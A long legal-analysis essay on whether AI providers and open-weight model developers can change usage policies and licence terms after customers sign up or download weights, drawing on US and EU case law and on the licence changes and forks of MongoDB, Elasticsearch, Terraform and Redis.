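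Newman and Sawicki left out the big cloud platforms and products that rely on private contracts, so their figures describe consumers and small customers much better than companies with lawyers. They also looked at each product's terms only once, so they can't show how often providers use their power to change those terms.

Providers' archives give a rough idea of how often terms change. OpenAI's usage-policy changelog averages about one entry every five months. The August version of its *Business terms* (2023) lasted less than three months before OpenAI issued another in November. Anthropic replaced the British version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) five months after it took effect. Google updates its terms less often, "every couple of years" according to its *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), an email sent on June 22 about changes due on July 30.

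Many revisions are trivial. Google Cloud logged five changes to its main platform terms between October 2025 and June 2026, and one of them only renamed a product. In May 2026 ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's business terms that only deleted two words from the header. Customers could judge their risk far better from a count of the revisions that took a permission away than from a count of all revisions.

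### US law: notice and good faith

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for their customers outside Europe, so rulings from courts there matter most. *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) concerned a company that took over Douglas's long-distance telephone service from AOL, then posted a new contract on its website with extra charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas used the service for four more years and said nobody had told him about the new contract. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the contract was only an offer, which he couldn't accept without knowing about it. The court said that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes, and that even one who did check would have had to compare the two contracts word by word.

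The same court applied this reasoning to Amazon's delivery drivers in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023). Amazon couldn't show that it had properly notified the drivers of new terms by email, so the old terms still governed. Anthropic's clause for US consumers, under which posting new terms is enough, looks vulnerable for the same reason. Anthropic could reply that its users agreed to the clause and so were warned to watch for changes. The court did not settle that argument in *Douglas*.

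*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) limits the kind of change a company can make even when it gives notice. In 1992 the bank told customers, in a leaflet sent with their bills, that they had to take disputes to arbitration. Their contracts let the bank change the terms, but a California appeals court held that this power covered only subjects the original contract had dealt with. The duty of good faith stopped the bank from adding a new kind of term that customers could not have expected.

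A new ban on a use would probably be valid under *Badie*, because people who sign up for an AI model accept a list of forbidden uses from the start and can expect the provider to revise it. Customers would have a stronger case under the ruling against a new clause that gave the provider a share in their business.

Blockbuster, a video-rental chain, could change its online terms at any time, and each change took effect when the company posted it. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal judge in Texas held that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory, meaning it didn't bind the company, because Blockbuster could have rewritten it even for disputes that had already begun. It made no difference that Blockbuster hadn't tried to. Newman and Sawicki cite *Johnson v. Continental Finance*, a federal appeals ruling from March 2025 that reached a similar result under Maryland law.

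In Maryland, a small limit on a company's power to change its terms can be enough to make the clause granting that power enforceable. In *Cheek v. United Healthcare* (2003), an employer could alter its arbitration policy at any time, with or without notice, and the state's highest court refused to enforce the policy. Three years later, in *Holloman v. Circuit City*, the court enforced a policy that the employer could change only once a year and with 30 days' notice. California courts often uphold an open-ended clause by reading into it a duty to use it in good faith. According to Newman and Sawicki, most US courts enforce these clauses, especially if the company has some obligation to give notice.

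In all of these disputes, customers or workers wanted to get out of a promise to arbitrate. The records firm wants to keep a permission, so the cases help it much less. Under *Douglas*, the new rule would be delayed only until the provider sent proper notice. If a court found the provider's whole contract illusory, as in *Harris*, the firm would have no right to the model at all.

OpenAI lets consumers reject an update to its arbitration clauses within 30 days after it takes effect, keep the last version they agreed to, and continue using ChatGPT. It gives them no such choice when it changes its usage policies. Safety is a fair reason for the difference, but the opt-out shows that a provider can keep users of the same hosted product on different terms.

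The *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* would give more consumers a similar choice. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved it in 2022. Under its default rule, a business that changes its standard terms during an ongoing relationship must give consumers reasonable notice and a reasonable chance to reject the new term and continue under the old one. Consumers who have that chance but keep using the service without rejecting the term are treated as consenting. The business must act in good faith and can't use a change to undermine a promise in the original bargain. Judges can follow a restatement but don't have to, and the contract can set a different reasonable procedure. A provider with the right to end the contract could also close the account and offer a new one on the new terms.

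The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has opposed quiet changes to how companies use people's data. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using customers' data more freely and disclose this only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment. The warning was a blog post with no legal force of its own, but it was based on section 5 of the FTC Act, which remains law. The commission had used that section in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which rented out customers' personal information after rewriting a privacy policy that had promised not to.

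The FTC has probably become less likely to take enforcement action against AI companies since then. In 2025 it removed many business-guidance posts published under the previous administration. That December it set aside an order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, citing the president's AI plan. The Rytr case did not involve changed terms, so it is only indirect evidence of how the FTC would treat an unannounced amendment. An unannounced ban on medical use would also differ from the FTC's earlier cases, which were about data that companies had already collected.

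### EU law: a valid reason and a real exit

EU consumer law requires more than notice. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind consumers if it puts them at a significant and unfair disadvantage. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a company alter the contract "without a valid reason which is specified in the contract". In open-ended contracts, however, reasonable notice and freedom to leave can be enough. Someone who has paid for a fixed year may therefore be better protected than someone whose contract runs until cancelled.

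The European version of Anthropic's terms gives changes to its services, legal and security needs, and preventing abuse as reasons for an update. It introduces them with "for example", so other reasons are possible. A rule requiring clinical review would easily fit the safety reason. A ban meant to drive users to one of Anthropic's own products would not, and a court could decide that the contract had never specified a valid reason for it.

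In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a dispute over a German gas supplier's price rises, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer's right to terminate must not be purely formal. A court should ask whether customers learned of the change in time and could switch supplier. A consumer could use this argument against a new restriction if every comparable model had adopted the same one. National courts have also limited consent by silence. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause that let Postbank, a retail bank, treat customers' silence as agreement to almost any change.

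Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, which has applied since January 2022, covers changes to the service itself. It applies to ongoing digital services that consumers pay for, and to many that they get in exchange for personal data. A company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as promised only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The company must also explain the changes clearly and charge nothing extra for them.

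Under Article 19, a consumer can leave free of charge if a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way. The company must give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days to leave, counted from the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer loses this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and it still works as promised, which gives companies a reason to grandfather existing users.

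If a filter starts blocking medical questions, that is almost certainly a change to the service. It is uncertain whether a new line in the usage policy also counts as one if the model answers exactly as before.

Neither directive protects the records firm, because it is a business. The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation does protect businesses. It bans retroactive changes unless the law requires them or they benefit the business user, and it requires at least 15 days' notice of other changes, or more if businesses need longer to adapt their products. However, it applies only to online intermediaries, such as marketplaces and app stores, that help businesses reach consumers. That might include a shop for chatbots inside a consumer app, but it ordinarily would not include a model that a firm calls from its own software.

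Even that limited protection may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws on digital platforms had largely overtaken it. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the repeal.

### Three changes to the same contract

Suppose a provider bans medical use of its model unless a clinician reviews it. The provider might give customers 30 days' notice or none, and it might also punish them for what they did before the ban. The table gives the likely results.

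| Change | Consumer | Business on standard terms | Business with a negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on future use, 30 days' notice | Binding in the US; binding in the EU if there is a valid reason and a real exit | Binding | Depends on whether the contract adopts later versions of the policy |
| The same ban, no notice | Generally not binding until the consumer is told | Not binding until the notice period has passed | Not binding unless the contract allows it |
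| Penalty for past use | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

Suppose a woman in France pays €240 on February 1 for a year of Claude and uses it to interpret her blood tests. On May 1 Anthropic announces that it will ban that use from June 1. Under the European terms, she can recover about €160 for the remaining eight months if she cancels before June 1. If the ban also changes the service, Article 19 gives her until July 1. A subscriber in Ohio could also cancel, but under Anthropic's US terms she would keep access until the end of her paid year and get no refund. If she kept using Claude after a proper notice, a court would probably hold her to the new rule.

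For a business with a negotiated contract, the answer may depend on the contract's wording. A new ban applies during the contract if the contract adopts the usage policy "as updated from time to time", but only from renewal if it adopts the policy as it stood on the day of signing. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers appears to take the second approach. A customer also needs to check which document prevails. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement ranked a customer's order form above everything else, but its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict.

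A promise from the provider's sales staff that medical use will stay allowed is much less reliable. Newman and Sawicki found that 67.4% of the products had a clause voiding earlier promises, and Anthropic's business terms have one too. Such a clause would also make promissory estoppel harder to argue.

A notice requirement keeps the old terms in force for a while, which can be a problem when the danger is real. Suppose Anthropic discovers on a Monday that Claude is recommending fatal doses of a common drug. It couldn't change its business terms at once, because the law hasn't changed, and it couldn't suspend the records firm for a breach, because the firm hasn't committed one. Anthropic could still make the model refuse such requests that afternoon. So a notice requirement wouldn't leave patients unprotected, but the firm's product would break without any change to its contract.

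A penalty for past use would be the hardest of the three to defend. If the rule began in June, the records firm did not break it in April. Anthropic's promise not to apply changes retroactively would also protect the firm, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement exempted disputes that arose before an update. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's consumer terms expressly let users in Britain sue for breach of contract if Anthropic suspended them in violation of the terms.

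But Anthropic can drop consumers, as well as businesses, without alleging a violation. Under the US consumer terms, it may end a subscription for any reason if it refunds the unused part. Subscribers it removes for a violation get no refund, so protection against retroactive rules may only preserve a subscriber's right to that refund.

A business that proves the provider broke the contract may not recover much. Anthropic's standard contract limits damages to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and the cost of a substitute. A business that had paid $60,000 in that period and wasted $200,000 of development work could recover $60,000 at most. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar cap but lifted it for gross negligence and willful misconduct, which might cover a provider that knowingly ignored a signed order form.

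These disputes will also produce few public rulings. Anthropic requires its business customers to arbitrate in San Francisco, or in Dublin under Irish law if they are in Europe or the UK, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement also required arbitration. A firm whose provider changes the usage policy may have to rely for some time on cases about telephone bills, credit cards and video rentals.

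## Whether a licence can be changed for weights already downloaded

The licence that came with a downloaded copy of a model's weights generally continues to apply to that copy. The developer can put stricter terms on its next release or stop offering the current one, but new terms apply to earlier copies only if the original licence provides for that or the user agrees to them. To end a use it once allowed on someone else's machine, the developer has to show that the user no longer has legal permission.

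If the medical-records firm downloaded its weights in January, it can ignore the June ban on unreviewed medical use unless something in the January licence lets the developer add to it. (Much of this assumes that copyright protects weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt.)

### Conditions and promises

A licence term can be a condition, which limits the permission itself, or a covenant, which is a separate promise. Breaking a condition can infringe the copyright, but a user who breaks only a covenant still has permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

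The Federal Circuit applied this distinction to free software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote a program for controlling model trains and let anyone download it under a public licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a rival program containing some of the group's files, without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of what it had changed. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused to order the company to stop.

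The appeals court disagreed. The licence let people modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met certain requirements, and under California law those words normally create a condition. The difference mattered because both sides admitted that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate. In copyright cases, courts in that region presumed at the time that the owner would suffer irreparable harm, which made an injunction much easier to get.

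Model licences mix the wording of conditions and promises. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, lets people distribute the model "provided that" they meet listed conditions. Its list of forbidden uses begins "You agree not to use", which sounds more like a promise. But the whole grant of permission is subject to the licence's terms, so a court could treat the forbidden uses as conditions too.

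Neither reading helps a developer add a rule later. The June ban was not a condition of the permission the firm received in January, and the firm never promised to obey it.

### Perpetual, irrevocable and terminable on breach

The dispute over the Open Game License was partly about whether a "perpetual" licence was also "irrevocable", meaning that its owner couldn't withdraw it from people who kept to its terms. If a licence is terminable on breach, the owner can end it when the user breaks a term. A licence can be perpetual, irrevocable and terminable on breach at the same time, because a promise not to withdraw permission from people who obey the terms doesn't protect people who break them.

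The right to terminate becomes much more dangerous if the owner can also rewrite the list of forbidden uses. The owner could ban unreviewed medical summaries, wait for the records firm to carry on as before, and then end the licence for breach. The word "irrevocable" would give the firm little protection, so the firm should first check whether the owner can change the list.

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is neither perpetual nor irrevocable. It lasts until terminated, and it includes only two grounds for termination. Meta may end the licence if the user breaches it, and the licence ends automatically if the user sues over intellectual property in Llama. This suggests that Meta can't end the licence merely because it has changed its mind.

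*Jacobsen* makes it harder for Meta to argue that a free licence is a favour it can withdraw. The court refused to assume that a free public licence has no economic consideration behind it, since developers can gain market share, reputation and improvements from users. Meta also gets something specific in return, because companies that distribute products containing Llama must display the words "Built with Llama".

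### What the main licences allow

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its open-weight Gemma models up to the third generation, and Meta's licence both list their forbidden uses on a separate web page. So did a non-commercial licence that Stability AI (2023), a developer of image generators, issued that December. The table compares these licences with OpenRAIL-M, and with Apache 2.0 and MIT, the most common open-source licences. The last column gives the most likely answer for the records firm.

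| Licence | Where the forbidden uses are | Wording on later changes | Can the developer add the June ban to the January copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | There are none | None | No |
| OpenRAIL-M | In the licence | None for the list, but users must try to run the latest version | Almost certainly not |
| Llama 4 | On a linked page | None in the licence | Probably not |
| Gemma | On a linked page | The linked policy reserves a right to update it | Uncertain |
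| Stability AI, December 2023 | On a linked page | The licence adopts the policy "as may be updated from time to time" | Probably, once the user has notice |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the easiest licences to interpret. Apache's grant is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. MIT uses neither word, but it requires almost nothing of users beyond keeping the copyright notice, so they have little to breach. Chae and colleagues found Apache on 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and MIT on 63. They argue that Apache leaves no room for limits on use, because section 2 grants broad rights without conditions on use, section 4 lists all the conditions for passing the work on, and section 9 doesn't require users to accept anything.

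A developer could publish a usage policy alongside an Apache licence and call the policy a separate contract, but it would then have to show that users had agreed to it. Someone who downloaded a Qwen model, whose card and licence don't mention Alibaba's usage policy, probably hasn't agreed to that policy.

Some developers have moved towards these standard licences. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in 2025. Gemma 4 has its own licence instead of Google's older terms. The older Gemma models stayed under those terms, in line with the general rule. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found open-source licences on 61.5% of the licensed models on Hugging Face and licences with use limits on 12.1%.

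### Remote restriction and the latest version

OpenRAIL-M's grant is perpetual and irrevocable, and the forbidden uses are listed in an attachment to the licence itself. A user whose work the list allowed in January therefore has good reason to think it will stay allowed. The records firm would have had trouble from the start, though, because the list already bans providing "medical advice and medical results interpretation".

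Two provisions in paragraph 7 could cast doubt on that. One reserves the licensor's right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise". This right covers only use that violates the licence, so the licensor can use it to enforce the existing list but not to extend it. The right also has little practical effect on a copy that never connects to the licensor's servers.

The other provision requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". A licensor could release a new version that forbids more uses and tell everyone to switch. Users could object that reasonable efforts do not include adopting a version that forbids their own business. They could also point out that the licence defines the model as the one it accompanies, which arguably excludes a successor released under different terms, and that no clause ends the copyright permission of a user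 who stays on an old version.

The duty to update also burdened people whose uses were permitted. Google's first Gemma terms contained a similar duty, and Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, disliked it because running your own model is supposed to protect you from updates that break carefully tested prompts. Both licensors later dropped the requirement. *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated three months after the original, removed it but kept the licensor's right to restrict use remotely. Google's 2026 terms state only that the company may update Gemma.

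### Which version of a linked policy applies

Llama's licence incorporates by reference an acceptable-use policy kept at a web address, much as Anthropic's commercial terms do. If Meta edits that page in May, someone who downloaded the weights in January needs to know whether their licence includes the January version of the policy or the current one.

The wording of the licence supports applying the version of the policy in force at download. It doesn't mention future versions, which a company can easily include, as Stability AI did in its 2023 licence. Meta also keeps a separate policy page for each version of Llama, which suggests that it expects to write new rules for new models rather than revise the rules for old ones.

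Meta could argue that anyone who keeps using Llama 4 accepts changes to its acceptable-use terms. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* provides that anyone who uses the model agrees to the policy, and it gives the address of the policy's "most recent copy". On this argument, a firm that runs the model in June agrees to whatever version is posted at that time. But the firm already had permission to run the model, so its continued use is weak evidence that it accepted anything new. The sentence about the most recent copy also gives only the policy's location, without stating that later versions will bind users.

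Google has a better argument because its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) opens by reserving the right to update the policy "from time to time". Even if a user agreed only to the version in force on the day of download, that version warned of changes. A user could answer that a right to edit a web page does not include a right to bind people who accepted an earlier version. The Gemma terms also state that they are the whole agreement and replace any others "as of the date of acceptance", which a user could read as fixing the agreement on that date. Any ambiguity would probably count against Google because it wrote the terms.

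Stability AI's 2023 wording leaves much less room for dispute, because the licence adopts later versions of the policy. The company would probably still have to give users notice, as in the dispute over Douglas's telephone contract. A company that hosts its model can email its customers, but a developer of open weights may not know who has a copy, especially if people downloaded it from somebody else's page.

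No court seems to have decided how a linked policy applies to model weights after the policy changes. If only the January policy binds the records firm, the firm has to prove what that policy contained, so it would be wise to save the page along with the weights.

The address a licence gives for its acceptable-use policy can also change. The online copy of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* links to a policy on Meta's developer site, but the copy Meta shipped with the weights links to a policy on the Llama site. The two pages may well contain the same rules, but someone who has only the downloaded file can't learn from it that the second address exists.

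Gemma's terms create a similar problem when the weights are redistributed. Anyone who passes on a copy must include a notice that Gemma is subject to the terms on Google's website. One redistributed Gemma 2 model on Hugging Face comes with Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), dated April 1, but the web page now shows terms modified two years later. A new user therefore receives one version of the agreement and a link to another.

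### Stability AI's 2025 policy

Stability AI tightened its rules on July 31, 2025. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans content relating to sexual acts, even if it is legal and shows only consenting adults. The policy expressly covers people who host the weights themselves under the company's Non-Commercial Research, Community or Enterprise licence, so Stability AI claimed control over what people made with models on their own computers. Those people include hobbyists and small businesses, because the Community licence is free for organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue (Stability AI, 2024).

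The strength of the claim depended on which licence each user had accepted. It was fairly strong against someone using a model under the December 2023 licence, provided they knew about the new rule. It was weak against people using early versions of Stable Diffusion under OpenRAIL-M, whose list of forbidden uses doesn't include sexually explicit content in general.

The new policy doesn't name OpenRAIL-M among the licences it covers, but its opening words apply to anyone who uses any of Stability AI's technology. The company's *Terms of Service* resolve most of the doubt, because if they conflict with other licence terms for a particular piece of technology, such as open-source terms, the other terms control. An artist who had made lawful erotic images with an early model could therefore reasonably continue.

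The only penalty in the policy is loss of access to Stability AI's products and services, which matters little to someone running a model offline. It mattered more to Civitai, a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced on July 29 that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator the next day to comply. Civitai's users lost hosted access to those models, though the policy change could not have stopped them from running the same models on their own machines.

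### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

A developer can also take a model down without changing its licence. In August 2024 Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model's page on Hugging Face and gave no public reason. Programs that fetched the weights from that address stopped working. But other people re-uploaded copies under different accounts, so most developers could fix the problem by changing the address in their code.

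The people who reposted the model didn't need Runway's approval, because Runway had released it under OpenRAIL-M. That licence gives everyone who receives a copy an irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute it, as long as they pass on the use limits and meet the other conditions. The right to distribute keeps the old terms open to newcomers. A hosted provider that lets existing customers keep their old terms can still refuse those terms to everyone else, but Runway couldn't do that once it had published the weights.

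### Why loosening is easier

A developer can tighten the terms for an existing copy only if it reserved the right to do so at the start or the user agrees. It can loosen them by granting another permission, which requires no modification clause or notice period because users have no reason to refuse. It can grant this permission to everyone or only to particular users, as Meta did when it exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from Llama's military ban.

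The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an explanation by people who helped write the OpenRAIL licences, invites users to ask the licensor to authorise a specific use that is forbidden but seems harmless. A clinic might get permission this way to use an OpenRAIL model to explain test results to patients, with a doctor checking each explanation, even though the licence's list of forbidden uses bans medical interpretation outright.

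But the developer can give away only its own rights. If several people contributed to a model, each licenses their own contribution and can't waive another's conditions. The same problem arises when someone has built a new model from the old one.

### What derived models inherit

People have made derivatives of most popular models, either by training the original further on new data or by training a different model on its output. OpenRAIL-M lets them release a derivative under any licence that keeps the original use limits, and they can add limits of their own. Its definition of a derivative includes a model trained on the original's output to perform similarly, though a court may not enforce the licence that far.

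Suppose the records firm trains an OpenRAIL model on discharge letters and supplies the result to hospitals. Its contract with them has to include the model's original list of banned uses. If the developer later drops a ban from the list, the hospitals are still bound by it until the firm removes it from their contract. If the developer publishes a longer list for its next model, neither the firm nor the hospitals have to adopt it for the model they already have.

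Gemma's terms likewise require anyone who distributes a descendant to pass on Google's use limits, but those limits are on the linked page, so recipients also can't be sure which version applies. A breach also has harsher consequences, because if Google ends the agreement, the user has to delete the original model and every descendant in its possession. The records firm could lose months of its own training work along with the weights it started from.

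Llama's licence requires a copy of the agreement to accompany each model derived from Llama. Developers own the changes they make, but Meta's use policy still applies to the parts of Llama that remain in the model. The less restrictive Apache licence lets a company add use limits to its own modified version of a model, but anyone who dislikes them can go back to the original.

The licence label on a model built from another model can be misleading. Chae and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to the terms of the models they were built from as well as to the MIT licence. A company that saw only "MIT" on a model built from Llama might think no uses were forbidden.

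Open RAIL-M also doesn't make clear who can enforce its use limits on a model derived from the original. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) imagines that one group releases a model, a company improves it, and the company's customer uses it to harass somebody. The licence requires the company to include the use limits as an "enforceable provision" in its contract with the customer, but doesn't specify whether the company has to enforce them, or whether the original group or the victim can do so instead.

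Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could settle these questions by requiring companies to act on violations and report them to the original developers, and by letting victims sue. A developer would have to include those terms before releasing the model, because under the existing OpenRAIL-M the developer can't impose them later on people who already have a copy.

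## What happened when databases and infrastructure software changed licences

Software companies can't take back copies that people already have either. Since 2018 several of them have put stricter licences on new versions of popular open-source programs and kept the old versions under their original licences. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share a program for any purpose, so Amazon and other cloud companies could sell access to databases that much smaller companies had written. The smaller companies switched to source-available licences, which let people read the code but restrict some uses. Here the restrictions applied mostly to competing services.

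Four of these changes, to MongoDB, Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis, happened long enough ago to show what users and contributors did next.

### MongoDB and the Server Side Public License

Until October 2018, the company MongoDB published the free version of its database under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets other people use it over a network must publish the modified code. A cloud company could comply by publishing its changes to the database while keeping the rest of its system secret.

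On October 16, 2018, MongoDB replaced the AGPL with its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). According to MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*, the only substantive change was in section 13. Anyone who offers an SSPL program to others as a service must publish the code of everything they use to run it, including the software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting. The law firm Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024) points out that the SSPL allows such a service but makes it so burdensome that companies will often prefer to buy a commercial licence. The software analyst firm RedMonk's commentary *OSS* describes compliance as nearly impossible in practice.

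MongoDB (2018) complained that cloud companies captured the value of open-source projects and contributed little, and it cited the roughly $300 million it had spent on research and development. The October 2018 licence change didn't affect customers with a commercial licence, people who used MongoDB's own hosted service, or firms that merely stored their data in MongoDB. The medical-records firm could have kept patients' files there as before.

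Earlier MongoDB releases stayed under the AGPL, but the SSPL covered everything the company released afterwards, "including patch fixes for prior versions". People who wanted to keep the old terms therefore had to do without the company's later bug fixes. Unity's promise about old versions had also depended on bug fixes.

MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, to approve the SSPL, then withdrew the request when approval looked unlikely. DevClass' *Red Hat/Fedora decide MongoDB’s SSLP doesn’t fit* reported that Fedora, a version of Linux, had put the SSPL on its list of unacceptable licences, and that its sponsor Red Hat had dropped MongoDB from its own product. Debian, another Linux project, excluded it too. But nobody started a lasting fork, an independent continuation of the last version under the old licence.

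Amazon released DocumentDB, a database that imitates MongoDB's interface without using its code, in January 2019. Some people took this as proof that the SSPL had worked. RedMonk replies that even Amazon couldn't have built and tested a database in the short time since MongoDB changed its licence in October, so the AGPL must already have kept Amazon away from MongoDB's code. If that is right, the SSPL wasn't the reason Amazon avoided the code.

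### Elasticsearch and Amazon's fork

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies build into their own products. Amazon began selling a hosted version in 2015. Grafana Labs' *Everything You Need to Know About the OSS Licensing War, Part 2* (2019) repeated a rumour that this service earned more than Elastic, the company that wrote the software. Grafana Labs sells open-source software itself and had little sympathy for Amazon.

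In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions of Elasticsearch would move from the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to a choice between the SSPL and its own Elastic License from February 3. Its main complaint was that Amazon profited from Elasticsearch without collaborating as open-source companies expect. The Open Source Initiative objected less to the licence change than to the announcement's title, "Doubling Down on Open". The initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* accepted that a company may need a different licence for its business, but called presenting the result as open source "deception, plain and simple". It added that outside contributors had donated work to a public project and now found it inside a proprietary product.

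Amazon forked Elasticsearch 7.10.2, the last version under Apache 2.0, and launched the fork as OpenSearch on April 12, 2021. Amazon's customers could keep buying hosted search, and anyone else could use OpenSearch under the old licence.

### Terraform and the Business Source License

Terraform sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in text files. On August 10, 2023, its maker, HashiCorp, moved new versions from the open-source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License (BSL), a template created by the database company MariaDB.

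The standard BSL lets people use a program freely for testing and other work outside production. A company that adopts it can permit more uses, and must name an open-source licence that will replace the BSL after a set time. *HashiCorp's New Licensing* explains that HashiCorp also permitted most production use, except for hosted or embedded offerings "competitive with HashiCorp's products". It set the period at four years, so code it released under the BSL in October 2023 returns to the Mozilla licence in October 2027, when rivals will be free to sell it.

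HashiCorp gave much the same reason as Elastic, that others were competing with it without sharing the work of development. It treated people who stayed on old versions better than MongoDB had, because it promised to keep adding security fixes to those versions under the old licence until the end of 2023, which was less than five months away.

More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the licence change. It didn't, and a group of users announced a fork on August 25. The fork, OpenTofu, launched in September under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects shared between companies. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) records that OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in April 2025. IBM owned HashiCorp by then.

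### Redis and the contributors it lost

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that applications can fetch it quickly. In 2018 the company behind it said in a blog post that Redis would always remain under the permissive BSD licence. On March 20, 2024, the company moved new versions to a choice between the SSPL and its own Redis Source Available License. Like Unity, it broke a specific public promise. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said cloud companies hosting Redis would no longer get the code for free.

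Redis depended more on people who worked elsewhere than the other three companies did. Two of the five core team members were outsiders, Madelyn Olson, an engineer at Amazon, and Zhao Zhao of Alibaba. Olson learned that she was no longer a maintainer when the company deleted her from the project's governance documents, according to DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license*. She and Zhao started a fork, which the Linux Foundation launched as Valkey on March 28, eight days after the licence change, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Applications that used only the open-source commands in Redis 7.2 could switch without modification, according to Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*.

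Foster and Germonprez's *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026) found a common pattern in the three cases that led to forks. The company accused others of free-riding and used the accusation to justify changing the rules on its own, which prompted a rebellion. There is some truth in the accusation, since cloud companies had an interest in continuing to use the software for free, but at Redis some of the accused were doing a large share of the work.

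### Who wrote the code before and after

The most detailed evidence comes from *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), which compares the three original projects with their forks. Dawn Foster, who directed data science at CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, counted commits (sets of changes submitted to a project's main code repository) and the lines they added and deleted. She identified each contributor's employer from GitHub profiles and email addresses, then searched LinkedIn and asked people in the projects. Because this was laborious, she counted only people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the others.

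The table gives her figures for the four projects that one company owned during the period. The shares don't add up to 100% because she left out people below the threshold.

| Project and period | Owner's employees | Their share of commits | Their share of added lines | Outsiders | Outsiders' share of commits | Outsiders' share of added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before the change | 67 | 92% | 96% | 3 | 1% | Under 1% |
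| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 91% | 96% | 2 | 1% | Under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, August 2023 to August 2024 | 99 | 95% | 95% | 1 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 | 34% | 80% | 2 | 15% | 7% |
| OpenSearch, September 2023 to September 2024 | 40 | 49% | 63% | 6 | 13% | 11% |
| Terraform, year before the change | 21 | 82% | 93% | 2 | 1% | Under 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 91% | 90% | 2 | 1% | Under 1% |
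| Redis, year before the change | 6 | 28% | 80% | 12 | 54% | 12% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 74% | 75% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no outside contributors after changing their licences because they had almost none before. At Redis, twelve outside contributors had made nearly twice as many commits as the company's own staff in the year before the licence change. Each of the twelve made fewer than five commits in the six months after it.

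The zero slightly exaggerates the loss, because Foster applied the same five-commit threshold to a period half as long, so an outsider who kept working at a slow, steady pace could drop out of the count. But she also found that the twelve stopped contributing, apart from a few who made one to three commits soon after the change, probably to finish work in progress. *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) counted everyone who had made even one commit to Redis in the four months before the fork. Of those 24 people, nine made none in the following year. Visser wrote for Percona, a database company that contributes to Valkey, but these counts come from public records.

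The forks differed in how many of their contributors had worked on the original software. Valkey had 29 contributors at ten organisations in its first six months, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) counted 52 at 13 companies over the full first year, 22 of whom had worked on Redis. OpenTofu had 31 contributors at 11 organisations in its first year, and none had contributed to Terraform before. OpenSearch started with a small team, mostly at Amazon, though nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change later worked on it.

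Foster concludes that the forks, especially those that started under a foundation, draw on more organisations than the originals did. This is true, but the work was shared less evenly than the number of organisations suggests. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the lines added to OpenTofu. Line counts can also mislead. Google's staff seem to have added 41% of Valkey's new lines in the first six months, but most of those came from two formatting changes.

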